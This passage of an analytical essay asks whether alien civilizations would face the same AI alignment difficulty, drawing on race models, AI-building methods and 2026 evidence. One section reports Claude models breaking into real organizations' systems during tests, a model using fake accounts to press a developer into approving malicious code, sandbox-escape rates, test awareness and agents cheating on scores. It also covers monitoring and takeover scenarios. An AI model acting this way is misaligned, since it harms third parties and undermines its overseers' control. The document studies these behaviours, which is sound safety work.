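Even when nobody is in a hurry, having more developers creates more chances to fail. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.9 chance of building a safe AI, their outcomes are independent, and a single failure is fatal for the species. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A hive mind that builds one AI with the same care has a 0.9 chance of success. To match that, each of the ten developers would need about a 0.99 chance. If the developers instead use the same methods and tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that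 all ten succeed is between 0.35 and 0.9.

Competition can also make each developer less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has some level of capability, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

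capability − safety

and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its level of safety while the others keep theirs the same.

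In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, so all n teams choose the same level of safety, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it, because it gets a success of its own instead of a rival's. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

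s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower the level of safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then counts for more in the race and skimping for less.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1, before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Under full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.3 takes precautions of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

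The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 2, from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

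Surprisingly, more information usually increases the danger, because teams that know everyone's capability cut their precautions when the race is close, whereas teams that know nothing can't tell whether it is close. But when enmity and μ, the importance of skill, are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

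The race is bad for the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives a formula for what each team can expect to gain from the race. With five teams, full enmity and full information, each can expect about 0.07. If all of them took complete precautions, the same team would win, and each could expect 0.2 before learning how capable it was. They would all gain by signing an agreement before they learned their capabilities, if they could rely on each other to keep it.

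None of this depends on the teams being human. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines μ, so μ could be part of the difficulty that all species share. The number of teams, their enmity and what they know about each other would vary from species to species. Two hostile ant colonies would fit the first row of the table, and a species with five fairly friendly nations would fit the last. The ants do slightly better on these figures, so having few competitors can make up for a good deal of hostility.

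In the model, a team can always make its AI completely safe by taking enough precautions. This is the main limitation for comparing civilizations, because the model measures only the damage that racing does and leaves out the difficulty of alignment itself. If a perfectly careful team would still fail half the time, a hive mind would too, and its freedom from competition would help much less than Soares suggests.

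People seem to respond to rivals roughly as such models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, playing in pairs, repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent did, and chose it more often when they were behind than when they were ahead.

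These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need confirming. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The level of risk had a large effect in a computer model of the same game, where strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, players who were always unsafe did best when the risk was low, and players who started safe and then responded to their opponent did best when it was high. A species that responded to risk as the model's players do would race less as the risk rose, which the people in the experiment did not do between 60% and 90%.

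### Whether competition makes all builders alike

Species that build AI might be similar to one another even if species in general differ widely. Riché argues that the beings with the most influence over a civilization's future in space are the winners of a long sequence of nearly winner-take-all races. He thinks there may be between ten and ten thousand such people on Earth.

Kinds of chemistry compete first, and he expects life based on carbon and water to win because it appears earliest and most often. Environments compete next, and planets that stay habitable for billions of years have the advantage. On each planet, the first species able to build a civilization then spreads everywhere and shuts out later ones. Within that species, regions with good farmland, energy and trade routes overpower the rest, and so do states that value science and economic freedom. Finally, the companies that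 first sell digital products on a huge scale can afford to build AI, and a few ambitious individuals shape it. If this happens on every planet, the builders of AI will always be intelligent, technically minded and competitive, whatever the rest of their species is like.

Riché also lists filters that remove civilizations before they spread into space, such as nuclear war and damage to the climate. These tend to remove species that cooperate badly. If half of all technological species were cooperative and half were quarrelsome, and 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second survived long enough to build AI, then 60% of AI-builders would be cooperative, a modest increase from 50%. Riché expects the filters to have much less effect than the races.

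He acknowledges that he hasn't reviewed the arguments against his view, and some of them are strong. The later races need competitors, so a hive mind would never go through them, and a species confined to one small continent might go through only some. He also admits that a race may be mild, removing only a quarter of the competitors. Groups often win such contests because their members cooperate well within the group, so a long series of victories doesn't necessarily produce people who are bad at cooperating. Most of his examples come from the history of one planet.

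Riché also weights civilizations by how much of space their descendants will claim, so fast, expansionist civilizations get most of the weight. The failure rate instead counts every AI-building civilization once. A species that spent a million years thinking before it built anything might count for little in Riché's calculation, but it would count fully in the failure rate, and it might well be one of the successes.

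Another reason to expect similarity is convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at the same solution to a problem, as birds and bats did with wings. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* that natural selection should operate on any planet with complex life, so animals there would face familiar problems, such as finding food and avoiding being eaten, and would often solve them in familiar ways. Those solutions may include social behaviour, since helping relatives, returning favours and protecting one's reputation can all be evolutionarily advantageous, whatever an animal is made of.

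Conflict seems just as widespread, though. *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa*, a review of social evolution, calls it an inevitable consequence of social life, even in groups of relatives, and describes how animals have evolved ways of policing it. If life elsewhere follows the same pattern, the typical species that builds AI cooperates within groups and competes between them, as ants and humans do, and Soares's hive minds seem rare. This is some evidence, but it is weaker than it appears, because all the animals biologists have studied share a planet and a distant ancestor.

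### What could stop the race

Competition doesn't have to determine what happens. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away or take up farming, or they died. Nobody at the time chose this outcome or could have prevented it.

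Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but nobody wants. Separate powers could agree to avoid them, as countries did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its rivals were doing. Without any of these, Assadi finds it hard to see what would stop competition from deciding the outcome.

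He offers no probabilities, but shows how to combine them. Suppose a species has a 70% chance of having no world government when it develops AI. Without one, there is a 60% chance that its powers can't coordinate, and if they can't, a 50% chance that defence is too weak to protect them. The chance that nothing restrains competition is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21%. The first probability might be much lower for a species descended from one enormous family, and the second might be higher for the warring ant colonies. The third depends more on physics and weapons than on the species. It would also have to include the chance that a colony able to hold off its neighbours' armies could not hold off a misaligned AI built by one of them.

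According to Assadi, even rational rivals can fail to reach an agreement if they don't know how strong each side is or have no way to make promises binding. He suggests that reliable lie detectors would help. This is compatible with the race model, in which knowing more about each other makes the teams less safe, because the teams in that model can't make agreements at all. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams with enough trust could agree to leave the equilibrium, and note that secrecy can get in the way of building that trust.

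The species whose skin changes colour when its members lie would face both effects. Its rival nations could easily learn how close each was to building AI, which would tempt them to cut corners in a close race if they had no treaty. If they did have one, they could check for violations by asking each other every day. Such a species would probably do better than humans if its nations were willing to negotiate, and possibly worse if they weren't.

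Assadi thinks that AI might eventually let a civilization choose its future, because machines whose goals don't change could enforce rules and preserve values indefinitely. But such machines can't protect a species during the race to build the first one. To get through that race safely, the species must already have a government, a treaty or a defence that works, or be lucky enough to have no rivals.

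## Whether others would build AI as humans do, and what the human record shows

A treaty or a world government gives a species more time to get alignment right, but how much time it needs depends partly on the kind of AI it builds. Humans make AI by training large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Human experience is a fair guide to what other civilizations will face if nearly all of them do the same, but much of it won't apply to those that use another method.

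### Search or design

Training searches for whatever adjustments raise a score, and nobody has to know how the finished system works. The alternative is design, in which engineers understand thinking well enough to write the parts of a mind themselves, as they would an accounting program.

The main reason to expect other civilizations to build AI by search is that search takes much less understanding than design. Evolution made human brains by search, without any understanding. Any intelligent species that evolved is therefore proof that search can produce intelligence, but it has no such proof for design. The history of AI on Earth fits this. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using ever more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

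Sutton's explanation is that computation kept getting cheaper, which might not happen everywhere. If its price halves every two years, it falls about a thousandfold in twenty years. If it halves every twenty years instead, the same fall takes two centuries, and researchers have ten times as long to develop a theory of intelligence before search becomes affordable. Humans also built AI using things they had made for other purposes. The chips that made large networks practical descend from chips for video games, and language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written. A species that played no games, communicated by scent and kept few records might have neither.

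Another species might also work out how minds operate before it had fast computers, if its brains were simpler or its members could observe their own thinking in detail. But human experience suggests that even a simple nervous system is hard to understand. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons, and thirty years later they still couldn't predict the worm's behaviour from it.

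A species will probably use whichever method works first. Training seems to be the more common method, perhaps by a wide margin, because its search needs only a score and plentiful computing power, but this is a guess based on one planet. A species could also begin with training and then use its trained machines to help design new ones that it understands.

### How the method changes the difficulty

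An engineer who writes a planner's goal by hand knows where the goal is and can read it. Developers of a trained network have to infer its goal from its behaviour and from what they can understand of its internals. The network may have a hidden goal that differs from the one it seems to have.

But with design, engineers must again state the goal in full. A network trained on a species' records picks up many of that species' concepts, whereas a designed machine has only what its engineers put in, including their mistakes. The moss species would probably do better with design because its goal is short, but it is less clear whether humans would. Writing a program by hand also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands all of it, as people who maintain old programs with millions of lines of code have found.

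The method also affects how many chances developers get to correct their errors. When capability grows with computation, they see a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. Suppose a method of building AI has 20 dangerous flaws, and developers find and fix half of the remaining flaws in each generation. On average, five flaws are left after two generations and about 0.02 after ten, so probably none by then. A civilization that already has huge computers when it discovers a working theory of intelligence might get only two generations, because it could run its first program at enormous scale immediately. Scarce hardware would also help here, by making the first machines weak.

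The calculation assumes that the flaws of strong models also appear in weaker ones. A flaw that appears only in a machine too powerful to switch off could not be found and fixed in earlier generations, however many there were.

### From steam engine to impossible

In 2023, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard it might be to align superintelligent AI. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in between, in order of difficulty. Engineers improved the steam engine over generations by tinkering. Apollo took a huge organized effort, but everyone could tell what success would look like. P versus NP is the question of whether problems with easily checked answers are also easy to solve, and mathematicians had by then been trying to answer it for about fifty years without success.

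Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks alignment is at the trivial or steam-engine end of the difficulty scale if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. He grants that humans could still fail in that case, but says "I don't expect us to fail there".

A forum essay from January 2026 argues that humans could easily fail at a problem they must solve on the first try. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not build a steam vehicle until 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which pumps had not needed, and allegedly drove the vehicle into a wall. The essay imagines an engineer in 1765 who has to build such a vehicle and will die if it has a serious fault. Inventors could manage the problem of steam engines because they survived most of their failures and tried again.

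The essay describes two ways a superintelligence could kill everyone even if alignment is fairly easy. Developers might align a model that isn't quite dangerous, then scale it up and find that their methods fail in ways a little more tinkering could have fixed. By then the new model is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor. Or the leading developer might know how to align its model properly but skip the work for fear of a competitor. The essay gives a guess of about 10% for the chance of extinction from misalignment, even if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over to superintelligence.

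Only the second of these stories answers Hubinger. He was talking about a world in which bad behaviour is easy to detect, which rules out a superintelligence that hides its bad behaviour during tests. The essay also argues that methods are unlikely to carry over because nobody can understand how a much cleverer mind will think. But people can sometimes predict what a mind will aim for without understanding how it thinks. A chess player, for example, can be confident that a strong program will try to win, even though they can't foresee its moves. Builders would still want better grounds for confidence than one such example.

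The story about brakes does identify something that every civilization shares. Whether it trains its AI or designs it, there must be a first time that it runs a machine able to take over, and no earlier machine can provide a full rehearsal. How big a step this is varies a lot. A species that moves in small steps is adding brakes to a slightly faster cart, and one that leaps is in Cugnot's position. Olah's scale is hard to apply to a comparison between civilizations for this reason. It compares alignment with projects that allowed failures along the way. (Even Apollo lost three astronauts in a fire on the ground before its first crewed flight.)

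### What Claude models did when they could get out

Everything known about alignment in practice comes from humans, and much of the best-documented evidence from 2026 comes from a single company. Findings about the problem itself should hold for every civilization, and findings about trained networks should hold for civilizations that train networks in a similar way. Findings about human haste or carelessness may not hold for anyone else.

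Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Carelessness played a large part in these incidents. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search through 481 million found no others as serious.

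Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked back that position (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The original position was partly right. A model that attacks a target after being told the target is fake hasn't revealed much about its goals, and a more careful species would have set up the test correctly.

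A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to explain this way. The institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the test's intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

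Human choices gave Mythos 5 the opportunity to deceive a stranger to finish a task, but its training presumably made it willing to do so. The loose test setup had the benefit of exposing that willingness. A species that sealed its tests perfectly might have had an equally willing model and never found out.

Anthropic has since built tests for this behaviour. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests that give a model a routine task inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The sandbox has a deliberate weakness, and something that would help with the task, such as a password or a file, is outside it. Nobody tells the model to leave or gives it permission. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first so that nothing real is at risk.

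According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, the tests cover more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 kinds of sandbox. They separately measure how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, uses what is there, and uses it without any reasonable justification. The newest Claude models, including Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found without justification in 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of unjustified use was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

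Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 five months apart. The theorems about proxies didn't change in that time, so the fall from 25.8% to 1.6% or less can't reflect a change in the inherent difficulty of alignment. Either the training improved or the newer model behaved better because it recognized the test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about which explanation matters more for the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic thinks that training models to respect boundaries may have contributed to the sandbox results but hasn't fully identified the cause.

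The newer models do notice tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, signals inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

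These figures suggest that awareness isn't the whole explanation. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally aware in the audits, yet in the sandbox tests Mythos 5.1 made unjustified use of outside resources in 12.7% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in no more than 1.6%. The comparison is rough because a model could recognize one kind of test more easily than the other.

Simple precautions also worked well. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when developers described the sandbox in the model's instructions and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When developers combined that description with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on the model's actions, unjustified use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. In the reward-hacking task, by contrast, an instruction to use only intended methods did not help. An instruction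 that sets a definite boundary may work better than one to respect the spirit of a task.

So most of the sandbox results seem to be about human training methods, and they are fairly encouraging for anyone who uses those methods. But good results are hard for any civilization to interpret. No builder can safely give an AI a real chance to take over just to see what it does, so every test of that behaviour must be fake, and a capable enough AI may notice. Human language models have an unusual number of clues that they are being tested, because they were trained on a good deal of what humans have written about testing AI. A species that kept such discussions out of its training data, or never wrote them down, could fool its AIs for longer.

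### How much a rating of "low" establishes

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It reasons that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they do have such misalignment, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the worst. The report lists several limitations, including that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. The company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents.

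Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, the evaluation group, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than it did from the public evidence.

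METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

It matters a great deal which layer the low rating rests on. As a simplification, the risk is

chance of misalignment × chance the model could do catastrophic harm × chance the safeguards fail

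With invented values of 30%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.15%, which most people would call low. If the next model is much more capable and the middle figure rises to 50%, the risk becomes 7.5%, even though the alignment and safeguards are no worse.

Every civilization that builds AI gradually passes through a period when its machines are too weak to overthrow it. An honest reviewer would rate the risk during that period as low whether or not the civilization later failed. The METR review is therefore useful evidence about the danger on Earth in mid-2026, but very little evidence about how hard alignment is. Its criticism of the company's methods is more informative on that question. If careful outsiders can't confidently rule out misalignment in a model that probably couldn't do much damage, they will find it harder to rule out in a model that could.

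Some of this weakness comes from haste. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. At 1.9, a year's progress takes a little over six months, and people who review models by reading reports don't speed up to match. Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A civilization under less competitive pressure could wait for the reviewers to catch up.

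Even so, waiting helps only if more time would produce better evidence. Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the company's approach is good if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are far beyond those methods. On Olah's scale of difficulty, extra time is very valuable if alignment is as hard as building a steam engine or running the Apollo programme, and useless if it is impossible.

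### Handing the work to AI

More time might matter less if AI could do the alignment research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel on a small model for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and applied it for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the agent could read what the others had tried before its next attempt.

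Each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that scored 80% on two tests and 0% on a third would therefore get 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This is a sensible defence against a machine that improves what its makers measure while making something else worse.

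Across the ten failures, the best methods achieved between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the possible improvement. For each failure, they also helped on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't generalize. We would expect this from the theorems about incomplete objectives, and other species should expect it too.

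Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, so part of its lead is probably luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a developer who wants 150 attempts will use agents.

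In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The process took about 60 hours and achieved 65% of the possible improvement on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This tested, on a small scale, a plan that many developers rely on, in which each generation of AI helps align the next. Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen across a large gap in ability.

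Fast, reliable scoring made all this possible. Anthropic had reported a similar success earlier in 2026, when nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap on another task with a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only during days of work, and that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. Feedback on capability is probably easier to get in every civilization, because a machine that can't do its job usually fails visibly, while a machine with the wrong goals may do the job very well. The researchers also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

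When no program can score research, someone has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human expert. Coin flips would do as well as the model about 4% of the time, so it had at most a slight ability to predict the researchers' preferences.

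Both sides might do better with more effort, since one reader estimates that the human judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test also leaves out the hardest cases. Anthropic says the researchers looked for pairs on which people agreed, because experts often disagree. If the experts who agree are all wrong about what will work, a model could get full marks by making the same mistake.

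The 60% score applies to current models, and a different training method might raise it quickly. But no species has an answer key showing which of two alignment proposals will matter for a machine it hasn't built yet. Its experts can improve their judgement only by finding out, often years later, which of their past choices were good. A long-lived species might have some advantage, because the researchers who made those choices would still be working when the results came in.

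## Why a probability for Earth is not a share of civilizations

An estimate of the probability that AI development on Earth ends well is not an estimate of the share of civilizations that succeed. Soares made a similar distinction in remarks that Matolcsi quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He wrote that giving humanity a 20% chance is different from thinking that 20% of the "Everett branches" starting from the present succeed. He guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", meaning that nearly all of those branches end the same way.

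In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe, called an Everett branch. Some branches have more weight than others, and these weights serve as probabilities. The 20% is a credence, or a person's degree of belief, whereas a share of branches is a frequency, which has a definite value whether or not anyone knows it. The same distinction applies to civilizations on different planets, even if the many-worlds interpretation is false.

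### One credence, many possible failure rates

Let q be the failure rate, which nobody knows. If Earth is interchangeable with the other civilizations in the class (a large assumption), then

credence that Earth fails = E[q]

where E[q] is the average of all the values q might have, weighted by how plausible each one is.

Suppose two astronomers, Ana and Ben, both think Earth has a 50% chance of failing to align AI. Ana is certain that half of civilizations fail. Ben thinks alignment is either fairly easy, in which case 5% of civilizations fail, or very hard, in which case 95% do. He finds these equally likely, so his probability that Earth fails is the average of 5% and 95%, which is 50%.

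Ana and Ben agree about Earth but expect very different outcomes elsewhere. Out of a thousand civilizations, Ana expects between about 470 and 530 to fail. Ben expects either about 50 or about 950 to fail, and would be astonished to find 500.

They would also react differently to news. Suppose Earth fails, and someone asks how likely it is that another civilization fails too. For a given q, the chance that both fail is q². Averaging this over the possible values of q, and dividing by the chance that Earth fails, gives

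chance that another fails, given that Earth has = E[q²] / E[q]

For Ana this is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.50, so the news from Earth doesn't change her estimate. For Ben, E[q²] is the average of 0.0025 and 0.9025, which is 0.4525, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.905. Earth's failure is 19 times as likely if alignment is very hard as if it is fairly easy, so Ben is now 95% confident that it is very hard and expects nearly all other civilizations to fail too.

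The correlation between two civilizations' outcomes is 0 if one gives no information about the other and 1 if they always match. Here it equals

(E[q²] − E[q]²) / (E[q] × (1 − E[q]))

which comes to 0 for Ana and 0.2025 / 0.25, or 0.81, for Ben. Nothing passes between the civilizations to produce this correlation. It comes from Ben's ignorance of q, and it would vanish if he learned the true value.

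The table adds two people who also put 50% on Earth failing. One thinks every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the other thinks either all civilizations fail or none do.

| Belief about the failure rate | Chance that another fails, given that Earth has | Correlation | Chance that ten civilizations all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% (Ana) | 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Anything from 0 to 100%, equally likely | 67% | 0.33 | 9% |
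| Either 5% or 95% (Ben) | 90.5% | 0.81 | 30% |
| Either 0 or 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A forecaster who gives only the 50% has therefore left out most of what we would need to know about other civilizations. The credence still sets a lower limit on how likely failure elsewhere is if Earth fails. If Earth is interchangeable with the others, learning that it failed can't make failure elsewhere less likely, because the average of the squares of the possible failure rates is never less than the square of their average. For someone who gives Earth a 20% chance of success, the chance that another civilization fails if Earth does is between 80% and 100%.

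The average, E[q], is enough for some purposes. If a random civilization replaced humanity, the expected share of humanity's good that it achieved would depend only on E[q], so Ana and Ben would agree about it. But they would disagree about anything that depends on how many civilizations succeed together, such as whether the survivors would have enough resources to help the rest.

Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) has an example that shows how Ben's kind of belief can arise naturally. A chemist is about to pour some of an unknown compound into each of a row of beakers, all holding water from the same source. The chemist might reasonably give the compound a 50% chance of dissolving in any one beaker. But nobody would expect it to dissolve in half of them, because the result should be the same in every beaker.

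Civilizations differ from each other more than beakers of water do. If some beakers were hot and others cold, the compound might well dissolve in only some of them. How close the truth is to Ben's belief depends on whether the uncertainty about Earth is mostly about the compound or the water.

### Logical facts and physical history

Soares made this distinction in a comment under Matolcsi's post. He wrote that someone might be 50/50 on humanity's chances because they can't tell whether "the underlying facts of computer science" let a civilization bumble its way into alignment or put the task far beyond it. These are logical facts, truths of mathematics or computation that are the same in every place and history. They include the theorems about proxies and whatever is true in general about which goals a given training method tends to produce. Physical history covers everything that could have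 gone otherwise, such as who was born, which company took the lead, and whether a war broke out at the wrong moment.

Many obstacles to alignment depend on both logical facts and a planet's history. For example, a civilization can use a safe training method only if one exists, which is a logical fact, and if someone on its planet finds it in time, which depends on history.

*Quantum Immortality*, a forum essay by Miller and Turchin, describes a game that separates the two. Before going to sleep, a player guesses the tenth digit of pi. During the night, seven coins are flipped, and quantum chance determines how they land. The player dies in the night unless the guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. The guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads, so the player's chance of surviving is 0.1 + 0.9/128, or about 10.7%.

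Suppose that 1,280 people on different planets play the game, and all of them guess the same number. If the guess is right, which has a credence of 10%, all 1,280 survive. If it is wrong, about 10 survive because of the coins. The average over these two cases, weighted by credence, is about 137 survivors, or 10.7%, but nobody should expect a number close to 137. Each player's credence is correct, but it is a very bad prediction of the share who survive.

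Miller and Turchin designed the game to illustrate a different puzzle, about quantum immortality, the idea that a person's consciousness always continues in some branch where they survive. By ordinary reasoning, a player who wakes up should be about 93% sure that the guess was right, because a lucky guess is much more likely than seven heads. But a player who believes in quantum immortality is certain of waking up, and so could apparently be 93% sure of the guess before going to sleep, without checking anything.

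The essay rightly calls that nonsensical, because the digit is the same in every branch. In the abstract of the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that someone who combines quantum immortality with pessimism about AI must reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning. Without quantum immortality there is no puzzle. The player's confidence in the guess rises from 10% at bedtime to 93% in the morning because the player has learned something in between.

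The essay also applies the game to AI, using the example of a pessimist who sees two ways for humanity to survive. The pessimist has 10% credence that they are wrong about the danger, which doesn't depend on quantum luck. If they are right, humanity survives only if it gets extremely lucky, which has a chance of 1 in 128. Their credence that humanity survives is again about 10.7%, but the share of branches in which it survives is 100% if they are wrong and 0.8% if they are right.

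In a later part of the essay, which is mostly his work, Turchin points out a difference between pi and alignment. Somewhere in a large enough universe, players much like this one are guessing other digits, and some of them win even if everyone who guessed the tenth digit loses. But if alignment is easy, it is easy for every civilization in every region of the universe.

This is too strong, because two civilizations can depend on different logical facts. Whether large trained networks can be made safe is crucial for a species that trains its AI, but matters much less to one that designs its AI by hand. Such species are more like players who guess different digits of pi. If each of the 1,280 players had their own digit, the number of survivors would usually be within about 20 of 137, and the credence would predict the share quite well even though every digit is fixed. A logical fact gives all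 civilizations the same fate only if they all depend on it, and the shared difficulty is the part of the alignment problem that meets this condition.

Turchin also lists other factors that he thinks affect the survival of every civilization in the same way, including how soon AI arrives relative to other dangerous technologies and how well civilizations can cooperate. Cooperation seems out of place on this list because, although technological species may tend toward a certain level of it, a hive and a planet of warring colonies would still differ greatly in how well they cooperate.

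### How much luck a failed Earth would have needed

Soares made his comment in September 2024, in an exchange mainly with Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Matolcsi had proposed that if humanity succeeds, it should run many simulations of societies about to build AI. It would then give ten planets in the real universe to any misaligned AI that took over in a simulation but left its makers alone. A real misaligned AI, unable to tell whether it was in such a simulation, would therefore have a reason to give up the one planet its makers live on.

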